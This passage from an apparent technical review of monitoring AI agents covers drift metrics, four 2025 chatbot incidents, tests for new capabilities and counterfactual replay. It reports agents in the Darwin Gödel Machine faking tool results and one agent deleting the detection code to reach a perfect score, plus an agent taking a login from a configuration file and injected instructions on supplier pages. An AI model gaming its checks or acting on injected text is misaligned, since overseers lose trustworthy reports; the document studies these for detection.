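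The best-known result, from Rath's simulation of 847 workflows, is that detectable drift emerged after a median of 73 interactions. This result uses a threshold of 0.85, whereas the method specifies 0.75. The index fell by 0.08 points per 50 interactions early in the simulation. At that rate, an index starting at 0.94, the initial value in one of Rath's control groups, would reach 0.85 after about 56 interactions and 0.75 after about 119. Rath gives no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how often a stable system would cross either threshold.

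Averaging can also hide a serious change. If agents abandoned their usual tools so completely that all three tool measures fell to 0 while the other nine stayed at 1, the index would be exactly 0.75. That would not count as drift, because the rule requires a value below 0.75. To estimate the harm from drift, Rath reports that human interventions rose from 0.31 to 0.98 per task in drifting systems. But the index includes the rate of human intervention, so part of that rise follows from how Rath defined a drifting system.

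Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, takes a different approach for coding agents whose weights are not accessible to the user. The software compares each user prompt with short "anchor" texts that describe good and bad working habits. An embedding model converts every text into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two such lists measures how similar the texts are. The score is

drift(*q*) = average similarity of prompt *q* to its three closest good anchors − average similarity to its three closest bad anchors

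with the averages weighted by the importance of each anchor. A score below −0.032, or a very close match with a single bad anchor, triggers an alert that the software adds to the agent's context.

Wang measures accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen good prompt above a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On 100 prompts written for the purpose, the AUC rose from 0.51 to 0.79 when Wang rewrote abstract maxims as descriptions of concrete tasks, and to 0.84 with a different embedding model. It reached 0.92 after Wang added ten anchors based on prompts that the system had misclassified in the same test. Wang acknowledges that the last figure does not estimate performance on new prompts. In the abstract, Wang claims an AUC of 0.83 on separate prompts from real coding sessions, but in the section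 on that test describes only the method, with results to follow.

Even the best result would mean many false alerts in ordinary use. The test used 100 prompts, half of them bad, and the system classified 84 correctly at its best threshold. If it were equally accurate on both kinds and only one prompt in a hundred were bad, about 95 per cent of its alerts would be false.

The larger limitation is that the score depends on what the user writes, not on what the agent does. The purchasing manager's request for current prices would get the same score whether the agent opened the spreadsheet or took a login from a configuration file. Hidden instructions on a supplier's page would not affect the score either, because they reach the agent through a tool. After messages inserted by the harness had caused many false alerts, Wang added a filter that skips them.

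In *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) estimate how much a message helps predict the next one, beyond what the message before it already predicts. In their tests, this contribution fell by 87 to 92 per cent when they replaced a message with one from another turn. The measure could reveal a harness that loses or misdirects information even though every component reports success. It doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. All 58 conversations between a person and a model came from one author.

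In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose a "behavioural fingerprint" that would show whether someone has swapped the model behind an agent's identity. The check would have to allow for the agent's normal variation, and a mismatch could also come from drift or a fault.

These studies provide little evidence from deployed agents. Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an alert threshold, a false-alarm rate or a detection delay, and neither Rath nor Wang followed a deployed agent through a change with a known date. Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. They list drift detection among the field's open challenges and found no trusted guidelines for monitoring methods. One participant said it is often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how".

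### Changes in an agent's composition

A company can also compare the parts of an agent with the list it approved. Campbell (2026), in *Agentic Shadow Infrastructure*, calls the approved set of tools, permissions, data sources and subordinate agents *B*(*t*) and the set actually running *E*(*t*). The difference between them is

*D*(*t*) = *E*(*t*) △ *B*(*t*)

where △ picks out everything that is in one set but not in both. If the purchasing agent has a new database tool that nobody approved, the tool appears in *D*(*t*) even before the agent has used it. A behavioural test would show nothing until then.

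Approved changes can cause trouble too. Suppose the company allows the agent to read confidential supplier contracts to check prices. Months later, another manager allows it to write to a folder that suppliers can open. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let the agent show one supplier another's prices. Campbell describes this as a case where the approved parts together can do more than the company's policy permits, although each change complied when it was approved. *D*(*t*) is empty in such a case, so the company has to check the combination as well as the list.

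Campbell presents a formal model with worked scenarios and makes no claim about how well it would work in practice. The comparison also misses anything that exists only while the agent is running and leaves no queryable record. But it can identify a changed part directly, unlike a shift in frequencies.

### Four changes in deployed chatbots

In 2025, users of three chatbots noticed that the answers had become worse or strange. The companies attributed four such episodes to four different causes.

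OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests tracked sycophancy. Early use had made the problem clear by 27 April, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version the next day.

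The update combined several training changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The release history was enough to trace the sycophancy to the update, but not to establish how much each change had contributed. OpenAI had intended the training changes but not the sycophancy, so this was behavioural drift caused by an authorised update.

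On 14 May, xAI's chatbot Grok spent several hours making false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the claims appeared in answers to unrelated questions. xAI found that someone had edited Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that day to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* adds that the edit had circumvented the company's review process and that xAI did not disclose who was responsible. If that person had no authority to change the prompt, this was a compromise, even if they worked at xAI.

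The dated edit explained these replies, but it may not explain others. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people were killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had not said whether the same edit was the cause.

In July, Grok published a series of offensive posts. This time xAI blamed a change in the code upstream of the bot, which had brought old instructions back into use, and not the language model itself. An investigator would therefore have needed the deployment history of the surrounding code, because comparing the model's weights before and after the posts would not have revealed the cause.

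The fourth case took longest to resolve. Users of Anthropic's Claude began to report poorer answers in early August, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models:

- From 5 August, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic on 29 August, it reached 16 per cent in the worst hour.
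- A configuration error on 25 August occasionally caused Thai or Chinese characters to appear in English answers.
- New code for choosing the next word exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The bug could remove the most probable word from consideration.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Such a fault is also hard to detect in an average because it affects so few requests. Suppose requests fail 20 per cent of the time normally and 40 per cent of the time when sent to the wrong servers. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, overall success falls by only 0.16 percentage points. A two-sample test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would need nearly a million requests in each window to detect that drop four times in five. If 16 per cent were misrouted, it would need about 2,500.

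Individual users could be much worse off than the average suggested, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one misrouted message during the period. Separate results for each type of server would have made the fault easier to find. Anthropic has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

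| Case | Cause given by the company | Record that settled it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April | Combined changes to training | Release history for the update; the effect of each change remained uncertain |
| Grok, May | Unauthorised edit to the system prompt | The dated edit and its text |
| Grok, July | Old instructions restored by upstream code | Deployment history of that code |
| Claude, August to September | Three faults in serving the models | Routing and deployment records, and a small program that reproduced the compiler bug |

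A CUSUM chart of complaints could have raised an alarm in all four cases. The alarm would have shown that something had changed but not why, because complaints are about as likely to rise after a bad training update as after a bad prompt edit or a serving fault. The last point at which the chart's score was zero gives an estimate of when the change began, so in the seven-week example, the company would look for changes around week 3.

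Anthropic saw negative reports spike on 29 August, the day it changed the distribution of traffic, but its engineers did not immediately connect the two. Even if they had, other causes would have remained possible, because the deployments behind the other two faults had taken place only three or four days earlier.

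## Testing whether a capability is new

If the purchasing agent starts querying the database directly more often, it may have gained a new capability, or only its propensity may have changed. To find out, the company can give the approved version and the new one the same task under strong elicitation. It can then swap parts between the versions, one at a time, to see which part accounts for any improvement.

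### Swapping one part at a time

Suppose the company removes the spreadsheet and asks for the current prices of 40 products, which the agent can find only in the copy of the supplier database. Under its ordinary instructions, the approved version fails in all 50 runs. This is little evidence of what it can do, because it usually just reports the missing spreadsheet and stops. The company therefore tells it to query the database and adds a worked example from an unrelated database. With this help, the approved version succeeds in 4 of 50 runs. The help can't include the finished query, because a success would then show only that the agent can copy.

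The new version succeeds in 42 of 50 runs with the same help. The approved version could already manage the direct query, so the query is not a capability expansion, but something made it ten times as reliable. The next table, again with invented figures, shows the successful runs out of 50 after each exchange.

| Part exchanged | New part placed in the approved version | Old part put back in the new version |
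|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 42 |
| Model | 10 | 35 |
| System prompt | 5 | 41 |
| Tools | 4 | 42 |
| Notes file | 33 | 12 |

The notes file accounts for most of the gain. Adding it to the approved version produces 29 more successes, and removing it from the new version produces 30 fewer. The company opens the file and finds a working query that the agent had saved after one of its rare successes. The new model may also help a little, but with 50 runs, either difference between the models could be due to chance.

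The company needs both columns because parts can depend on one another. If a new tool worked only with the new model, adding either one alone to the approved version would change nothing, so both would look unimportant in the first column. The second column would show that removing either one from the new version eliminates the whole gain.

The number of attempts is also part of the setup. With the same model, prompt, tools and notes, an agent would succeed far more often if the harness let it try ten times and kept any correct result.

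### Latent abilities and pass@k

Researchers call the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds pass@k. If a tester has run *n* attempts and *c* of them succeeded, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) estimates it as

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. For the approved version with help, *n* is 50 and *c* is 4. With *k* = 10,

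C(46, 10) / C(50, 10) = (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47) ≈ 0.40

so pass@10 is about 0.60, compared with a pass@1 of 0.08.

A simpler method would put the observed success rate, *p* = 0.08, into 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which gives 0.57. The result is too low on average because the curve flattens as *p* rises. Overestimating *p* therefore raises the result less than underestimating *p* by the same amount lowers it.

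A high pass@k in the earlier version suggests that the ability was latent. If an agent reaches the answer in 4 of 50 runs, it can already solve the task, and training or a saved note only has to make it do so more often.

Failure is harder to interpret. If none of the 50 runs had succeeded, then at 95 per cent confidence the true success rate could still have been as high as 6 per cent, and pass@10 as high as 45 per cent. Anyone claiming that an ability is new should therefore state how many attempts the earlier version was given.

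### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way usually do better on the first attempt. Researchers who train language models disagree about whether these models can also solve problems that the base model, the version before this training, could not solve at all.

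*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained counterparts in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Both received the same prompts, without worked examples. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

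A model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, especially with hundreds of attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had solved 25 very hard problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and had at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Programming tasks, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test, showed the same pattern. The models were given no worked examples, which strengthens the finding because the base models might have done even better with them.

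Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, had a different effect. The distilled model that Yue and colleagues tested beat its base model at every *k*. They left open whether much longer reinforcement learning could do the same. *ProRL* (2025) argued for prolonged training, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

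Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that an average can also hide new abilities. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 7,500 mathematics problems, and the model attempted each problem eight times per round. If one of the eight attempts succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, so the estimated chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or practically 1. Further training on that problem can barely improve pass@256, but it concentrates the model on fewer kinds of solution. Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the average fell.

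Some of these gains could be luck. A model that solves a problem once in every 500 attempts on average has a 60 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the problem might look newly solved in the next test even if the model had not changed. Better evidence comes from a second experiment, in which Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Their final method raised it from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, while a standard method lowered it to 46.7 per cent. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gain over the base model is three problems.

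Cai and colleagues explain why ordinary RLVR learns little from the problems a model can't yet solve. A common training method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / (*σ* + *ε*)

Here *r*ᵢ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, *r̄* is the average over the group, *σ* is the standard deviation and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. *A*ᵢ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the attempt. If every attempt fails, every *A*ᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Chen and colleagues avoid this by giving each failed attempt its own negative score, so the model still learns to avoid those attempts.

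Cai and colleagues instead add a teacher's solutions to the training. In each of three rounds, they find problems near the limit of what the model can solve, show it structured solutions to 20 of them, and then continue with reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions added outside knowledge, so this result fits the earlier finding on distillation and doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone creates abilities.

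Results may differ for agents that use tools, because an agent can learn something in one step that it needs for the next. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent and gave it 64 attempts at each question, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt. In one set of 100 questions, the agent had to find one fact before it could search for another, such as a film's director and then the director's nationality. The base agent solved 77 of these questions at least once. The trained agent solved 81, gaining five and losing one.

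This is weak evidence of expansion. If each of those six questions had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur 22 per cent of the time. On the control, mathematics problems without tools, the trained agent gained three problems and lost three. The comparison with an agent that learned from expert solutions to the same training questions is more convincing. That agent solved only 73 of the 100. The reinforcement-trained agent solved nine that the imitation-trained agent could not, and failed only one that the imitation-trained agent solved.

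Zhai and colleagues also conclude that training made the agent favour strategies the base agent already had. If so, the base agent might have solved some of the five new questions with more than 64 attempts, and whether they count as new would depend on how many attempts the test allowed.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. A long problem requires many correct steps in a row, and their probabilities multiply. If a model gets each of ten steps right half the time, it completes all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 90 per cent, it completes all ten about 35 per cent of the time, even though it has learned no new step.

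*Composition-RL* (2026) reports a gain that fits this account. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on problems that combine two simpler ones raised its accuracy from 46.4 to 73.7 per cent on problems that combine three. But accuracy here is an average over eight attempts, so it doesn't distinguish newly solvable problems from those the model now solves more consistently.

Studies of the models' internal workings have not settled the matter. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in reinforcement learning and active by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the model's final choice of words but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. Both findings could be right, because they concern different parts of the model's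 processing.

The evidence from these mostly small models suggests that ordinary RLVR mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, and probably adds a few new ones while losing others. A tester who looks only at average scores would miss both the additions and the losses. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the problems that the base model solved and the trained model lost, along with the final score. The company would compare the two versions of the purchasing agent task by task.

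### Sudden emergence and the choice of metric

An earlier dispute concerned abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as developers built larger models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

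In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts their argument that all-or-nothing scores produce apparent jumps where continuous scores show smooth, predictable progress. The purchasing agent's test has the same weakness if a run counts as a success only when all 40 prices are right. An agent that gets each price right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, passes 13 per cent of its runs. At 99 per cent per price, it passes 67 per cent, so a modest improvement in accuracy would look like a new ability.

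The choice of metric does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two exam-style benchmarks with continuous measures, including the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Performance still improved abruptly once the model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models from different random starting points to do addition and found that the results fell into separate clusters even under a continuous measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that metrics explain some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which jumps reflect a real change in a model's mechanisms.

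Changing the scoring rule can make a model appear to improve when the model hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues accepted a correct boxed answer anywhere in a response, whereas a stricter rule requires the answer to appear in a particular place. The looser rule raised the base model's scores on every benchmark. If they had applied it only to the trained model, part of the difference between the two models' scores would have come from the rule but looked like learning.

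The purchasing company should therefore score stored runs of both versions with the same program and count correct prices as well as perfect reports. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also advises separating easy tasks from hard ones, varying the prompts and removing worked examples before calling an ability emergent.

### Skills and tools that an agent saves

The query in the purchasing agent's notes is a small example of a gain outside the model's weights. Some agents build up stores of reusable work deliberately. *Lifelong Robot Library Learning* (2024) describes a robot controller that works in two phases. In the first, a language model proposes tasks, writes code to carry them out and checks the results. In the second, the system groups similarly structured successful programs, turns what they share into reusable skills and replays past tasks with them. Later programs can call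 a skill by name instead of specifying every movement again.

Other agents write their own tools. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, a programming agent that changes its harness, especially its tools, while working on a task. An agent like this can be different at the end of a task than it was at the start, even though its developer has released no update.

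Swapping skill libraries shows how much such an agent's performance depends on its saved skills. The tester gives the saved skills to the earlier version and runs the new version with an empty library. If the earlier version gains the ability and the new version loses it, copying the saved skills may give another agent the same ability, and deleting them may remove it. Retraining the model would be the wrong remedy for such an unwanted skill. However, if the model wrote the skill unaided, it may be able to write it again, as the purchasing agent could, having succeeded in 4 of 50 runs.

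### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) took self-editing further by letting a programming agent rewrite its own harness. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the Darwin version makes a change and tests the result.

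The system began with a single agent, which had a command line, a simple file editor and a model whose weights stayed fixed throughout. It then repeated the following steps 80 times:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scores make an agent more likely to be picked, and having many offspring makes it less likely.
2. A model examines the parent's test logs and proposes an improvement.
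3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks in existing Python projects, rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other changes, the agents learned to replace a single passage instead of overwriting a whole file. They also began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best. Some of the gain may therefore have come from extra attempts at tasks the original agent could sometimes solve.

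These results come from older models, but the experiment is still a useful example of a component swap. Because the weights did not change, the gain had to come from the harness. Zhang and colleagues then put different models into the original harness and the best one the system had produced for SWE-bench:

| Model | Original harness | Self-edited harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), used during the search | 20.0 per cent | 50.0 per cent |
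| o3-mini | 23.0 per cent | 33.0 per cent |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 per cent | 59.5 per cent |

The self-edited harness helped all three models, though by very different amounts. The table also shows how testing in only one setup can mislead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse than its predecessor in the original harness but 9.5 points better in the self-edited one.

In a separate experiment, an agent gamed the measure used to score it. The model sometimes wrote text that looked like output from a tool it had not used, including made-up test results. To detect this, Zhang and colleagues had the harness record special markers whenever the agent used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model had imitated a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points, averaged over three programming tasks.

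Agent 96 in the archive reduced the problem and scored 1.67. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications to its line of ancestors, but it did so by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. This left the detector with nothing to find, though the problem was not solved. The detection code was hidden from the agents, and this kind of gaming was more common when they could see it.

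Zhang and colleagues don't describe how they first noticed the trick. But the archive linked each agent to its parent and to the change between them, so a reviewer could compare the two versions and see the deleted lines. A reviewer who had only the scores would have ranked agent 114 first.

In this system, the agents could not alter the archive or the procedure for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, including one called Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. A company running such a system would need to keep the version history where the agent can't rewrite it.

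### What counts as a beneficial expansion

A new ability is a beneficial expansion if it meets the definition of an expansion, stays within the agent's permissions, doesn't come from exploiting the scorer, and still shows a gain on fresh tasks, meaning tasks that played no part in building or selecting the new version. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested agents on fresh tasks by switching benchmarks. The best agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's 14.2. The gain was much smaller for the best agent from the Polyglot search, which scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with the original agent's 20.0.

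For the purchasing agent, fresh tasks might involve a supplier whose prices are in a table that the saved query doesn't use. If the agent fails these tasks, it has a useful shortcut for one table rather than a general ability to query databases.

The company can check an agent's permissions by looking at which login it used and what that login allows. By this standard, the coordination among agents during the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face would not count as a new capability, even if no earlier agents could have managed it.

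To check for gaming, the company can change some prices in the test database just before a run. An agent that queries the database will report the changed prices, while one that found the scorer's list of expected answers will report the old ones. A person should also read some of the successful runs, since a perfect score can come from a disabled check.

The company should also test the new version on tasks that the approved version could already do. Suppose the new version can query any supplier's table but no longer detects prices in the wrong currency. The new querying ability may be a real expansion, but the company would have to weigh it against the loss before approving the new version.

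## Tracing an action to what the agent read, remembered and reasoned

Comparing versions can show that an agent has changed, but an investigator often starts with one action in one run. When the purchasing agent queried the supplier database directly, the model's context contained the system prompt, the manager's request, the notes file, several suppliers' pages and the agent's own earlier steps. Any of these could have led to the query. The investigator can test each one by changing only that input and repeating the episode.

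### Counterfactual replay

Counterfactual replay estimates how much one input contributed to an action:

1. The investigator restores the text that the model had received just before it decided on the action, along with the same model, settings and tools.
2. They run the agent from that point many times and record how often the action occurs.
3. They remove the suspected input, or replace it with something neutral, and leave everything else alone.
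4. They run the agent the same number of times again and compare the two rates.

The effect of the input is the difference:

effect = P(action | input) − P(action | input removed)

The second step is necessary because the original run may have been rare. Replacing the input is usually safer than deleting it, because a web request that returns nothing is unusual and could itself change what the agent does next.

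Suppose the investigator suspects a supplier's page that contains a sample database query. In these invented figures, each condition has 100 runs:

| Condition | Runs with a direct query |
|---|---|
| Everything as in the original run | 62 |
| Supplier's page replaced by a similar page without a query | 9 |
| Only the passage with the query removed | 11 |
| A different supplier's page replaced | 60 |

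The effect of the page is 0.62 − 0.09 = 0.53. Its standard error is

√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ) = √( 0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.09 × 0.91/100 ) ≈ 0.056

so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.42 to 0.64. With only ten runs per condition, and six queries against one, it would run from 0.14 to 0.86. That would still implicate the page, but it would be too wide to compare the page with another input.

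The last two rows rule out other explanations. Removing the passage has almost the same effect as replacing the whole page, so the rest of the page matters little. Replacing a different page changes almost nothing, so the drop does not come from the editing itself.

If the page never makes a direct query less likely, the rates imply that in about 53 of the 62 runs with a query, the agent would not have made one without the page. The probability that the original query depended on the page is therefore about 53/62, or 85 per cent.

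### Randomness, live tools and joint causes

Averaging over many runs reduces the effect of random sampling, but some variation comes from the machines running the model. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that hosted models vary even at settings meant to remove randomness, partly because the calculations depend on how many requests the provider processes together. A local model replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed. Because replays can differ, Shah's software measures how often they reproduce the original action.

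*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a way to remove most of the sampling noise. A program can choose each word by adding a random number to the log-probability of every candidate and taking the highest total. If the harness stores those random numbers, an investigator can edit the prompt and rerun the model with the same numbers, so that any change in the action comes from the edit rather than from new random numbers. A company that rents its model from a provider usually has no access to these numbers, and nobody can reconstruct them after an incident.

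Two runs can also quickly become hard to compare. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed the action a web-browsing agent had originally chosen and ran the agent again. One step later, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs in only 28 per cent of pairs, and the two runs were often on different parts of the website.

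*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the earlier steps of the run fixed, editing the context at one decision and sampling only that decision. This takes little compute, and the investigator can see which tool the model requests without running it. But the method misses effects that appear only in later steps. For example, without the supplier's page, the purchasing agent might open the spreadsheet first, find it out of date and query the database two steps later.

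Longer replays need tools that respond, but two hundred replays with working e-mail would send the purchasing manager two hundred reports. The company can return recorded results for requests from the original run, though a replay may produce requests with no recorded result. Shah leaves real tools with side effects out of scope. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) replayed a real incident with a simulator that produced realistic tool results and had no internet access. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because a model that recognises the simulation may behave differently.

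Replay can also give a false negative when two inputs are each sufficient. Suppose the sample query appears both on the supplier's page and in the notes file. Removing just one leaves the rate at about 62 per cent, so each looks irrelevant. Removing both lowers the rate to 9 per cent.

When two steps cause a failure only together, the error goes the other way, and their measured effects add up to too much. Shah built an artificial run that ended badly only if two particular steps both went wrong. The published figures imply that each step goes wrong 30 per cent of the time when repeated. Repeating both therefore lowers the rate of bad outcomes from 100 per cent to 9 per cent, a drop of 91 percentage points. Repeating only the second step lowers it by 70 points. Repeating the first step also repeats the second, so it lowers the rate by the full 91 points. The two effects add up to 161 points,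 70 more than the steps' combined effect.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, solves this by averaging each step's contribution over every possible order of fixing the steps. The step fixed first adds 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21, and the step fixed second adds 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. Each step comes first in half the orders, so each gets the average, 0.455. Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, with almost nothing for an irrelevant third step. This confirms the calculation on an artificial example but is little evidence of accuracy on real agents.

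The number of runs required limits how far an investigator can take these methods. If the purchasing agent's context has 20 passages, removing one at a time and running the agent 100 times for each takes 2,000 runs. Doing the same for every pair takes another 19,000.

### Scoring passages before replaying them

Cheaper methods rank the passages first, so that the investigator replays only the most likely ones. In *ContextCite* (2024), Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep the model's original output fixed, remove random sets of passages and calculate how probable that output remains. They then fit a simple equation:

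log-odds of the output ≈ *b* + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

Here *z*ᵢ is 1 if passage *i* is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight *w*ᵢ is the passage's score. The fitting procedure assumes that most weights are zero, so as few as 32 random removals can be enough. Each removal takes one pass through the model, because the model does not have to generate new text.

Random removal also handles duplicates better. In the example with two copies of the query, suppose each copy is missing half the time. When the supplier's page is present, the agent queries the database in 62 per cent of runs. When the page is missing, the rate is 62 per cent if the notes file still has the query and 9 per cent if it doesn't, which averages 35.5 per cent. Each copy therefore shows an effect of about 27 percentage points, whereas removing them one at a time showed none.

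Very long contexts need a different search, so *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) divides the text into groups, scores each group, keeps the highest-scoring ones and splits them again until single passages remain. This can still take hundreds of seconds for one output. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses attention weights, the numbers inside the model that determine how much each earlier word contributes to the next. It averages only the largest weights in each passage, because including the many small ones would hide a passage that matters.

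Researchers test such methods by planting malicious passages in long documents and checking how many appear among the top-ranked passages. In its own tests, *AttnTrace* found them more accurately and faster than *TracLLM*. A planted passage is often strong enough to determine the output by itself. If the purchasing agent's habit came from fifty slightly slanted notes, each would get only a small score, and good results on planted passages would not show that the method could find their combined influence. Attention weights also measure where information flows, not what would happen without it, so a high score can justify a replay but can't replace one.

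### Finding the responsible step

An agent often decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent reads a message with a hidden demand for a refund, looks up the order, decides to pay and then issues the refund.

Shah finds the decision by repeating each step in turn, along with everything after it, and looking for the last step where a new choice can still change the outcome. Suppose the purchasing agent reads the supplier's page, plans a direct query, looks for a login and runs the script. If the investigator repeats the run from the planning step, 62 of 100 runs end in a direct query. If they start from any later step, all 100 do, so the agent committed to the direct query at the planning step.

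This also determines where to start a counterfactual replay. If the investigator restores the run to a point after the agent wrote its plan and then removes the supplier's page, the plan is still in the context. The agent will probably follow it, and the page will seem to have had no influence even if it shaped the plan.

Replaying every step takes a lot of computation, so researchers have tried using language models to find the responsible step from the log alone. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 per cent. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

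Later methods did better by making the model reason about alternatives. In *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025), West and colleagues prompted a model to infer why a step went wrong, propose a correction and predict what would have followed. On the same benchmark, the model correctly identified the faulty step in about 47 per cent of the logs from automatically generated systems and about 29 per cent of those from hand-built ones. The model predicts the alternative run without executing it, so its answer is still a judgement based on the log's text.

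*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes methods that test a step's effect by changing it. CausalFlow replaces a suspected step with a workable one and checks whether the task succeeds. For groups of agents, C3 keeps the conversation fixed up to one agent's decision, samples other messages the agent could have sent and compares the results. Task success is a clear test when the original task failed, but it is less useful for the purchasing agent, which completed its report. In that case, an investigator has to check whether the agent still makes the direct query.

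### Injected instructions and accumulated context

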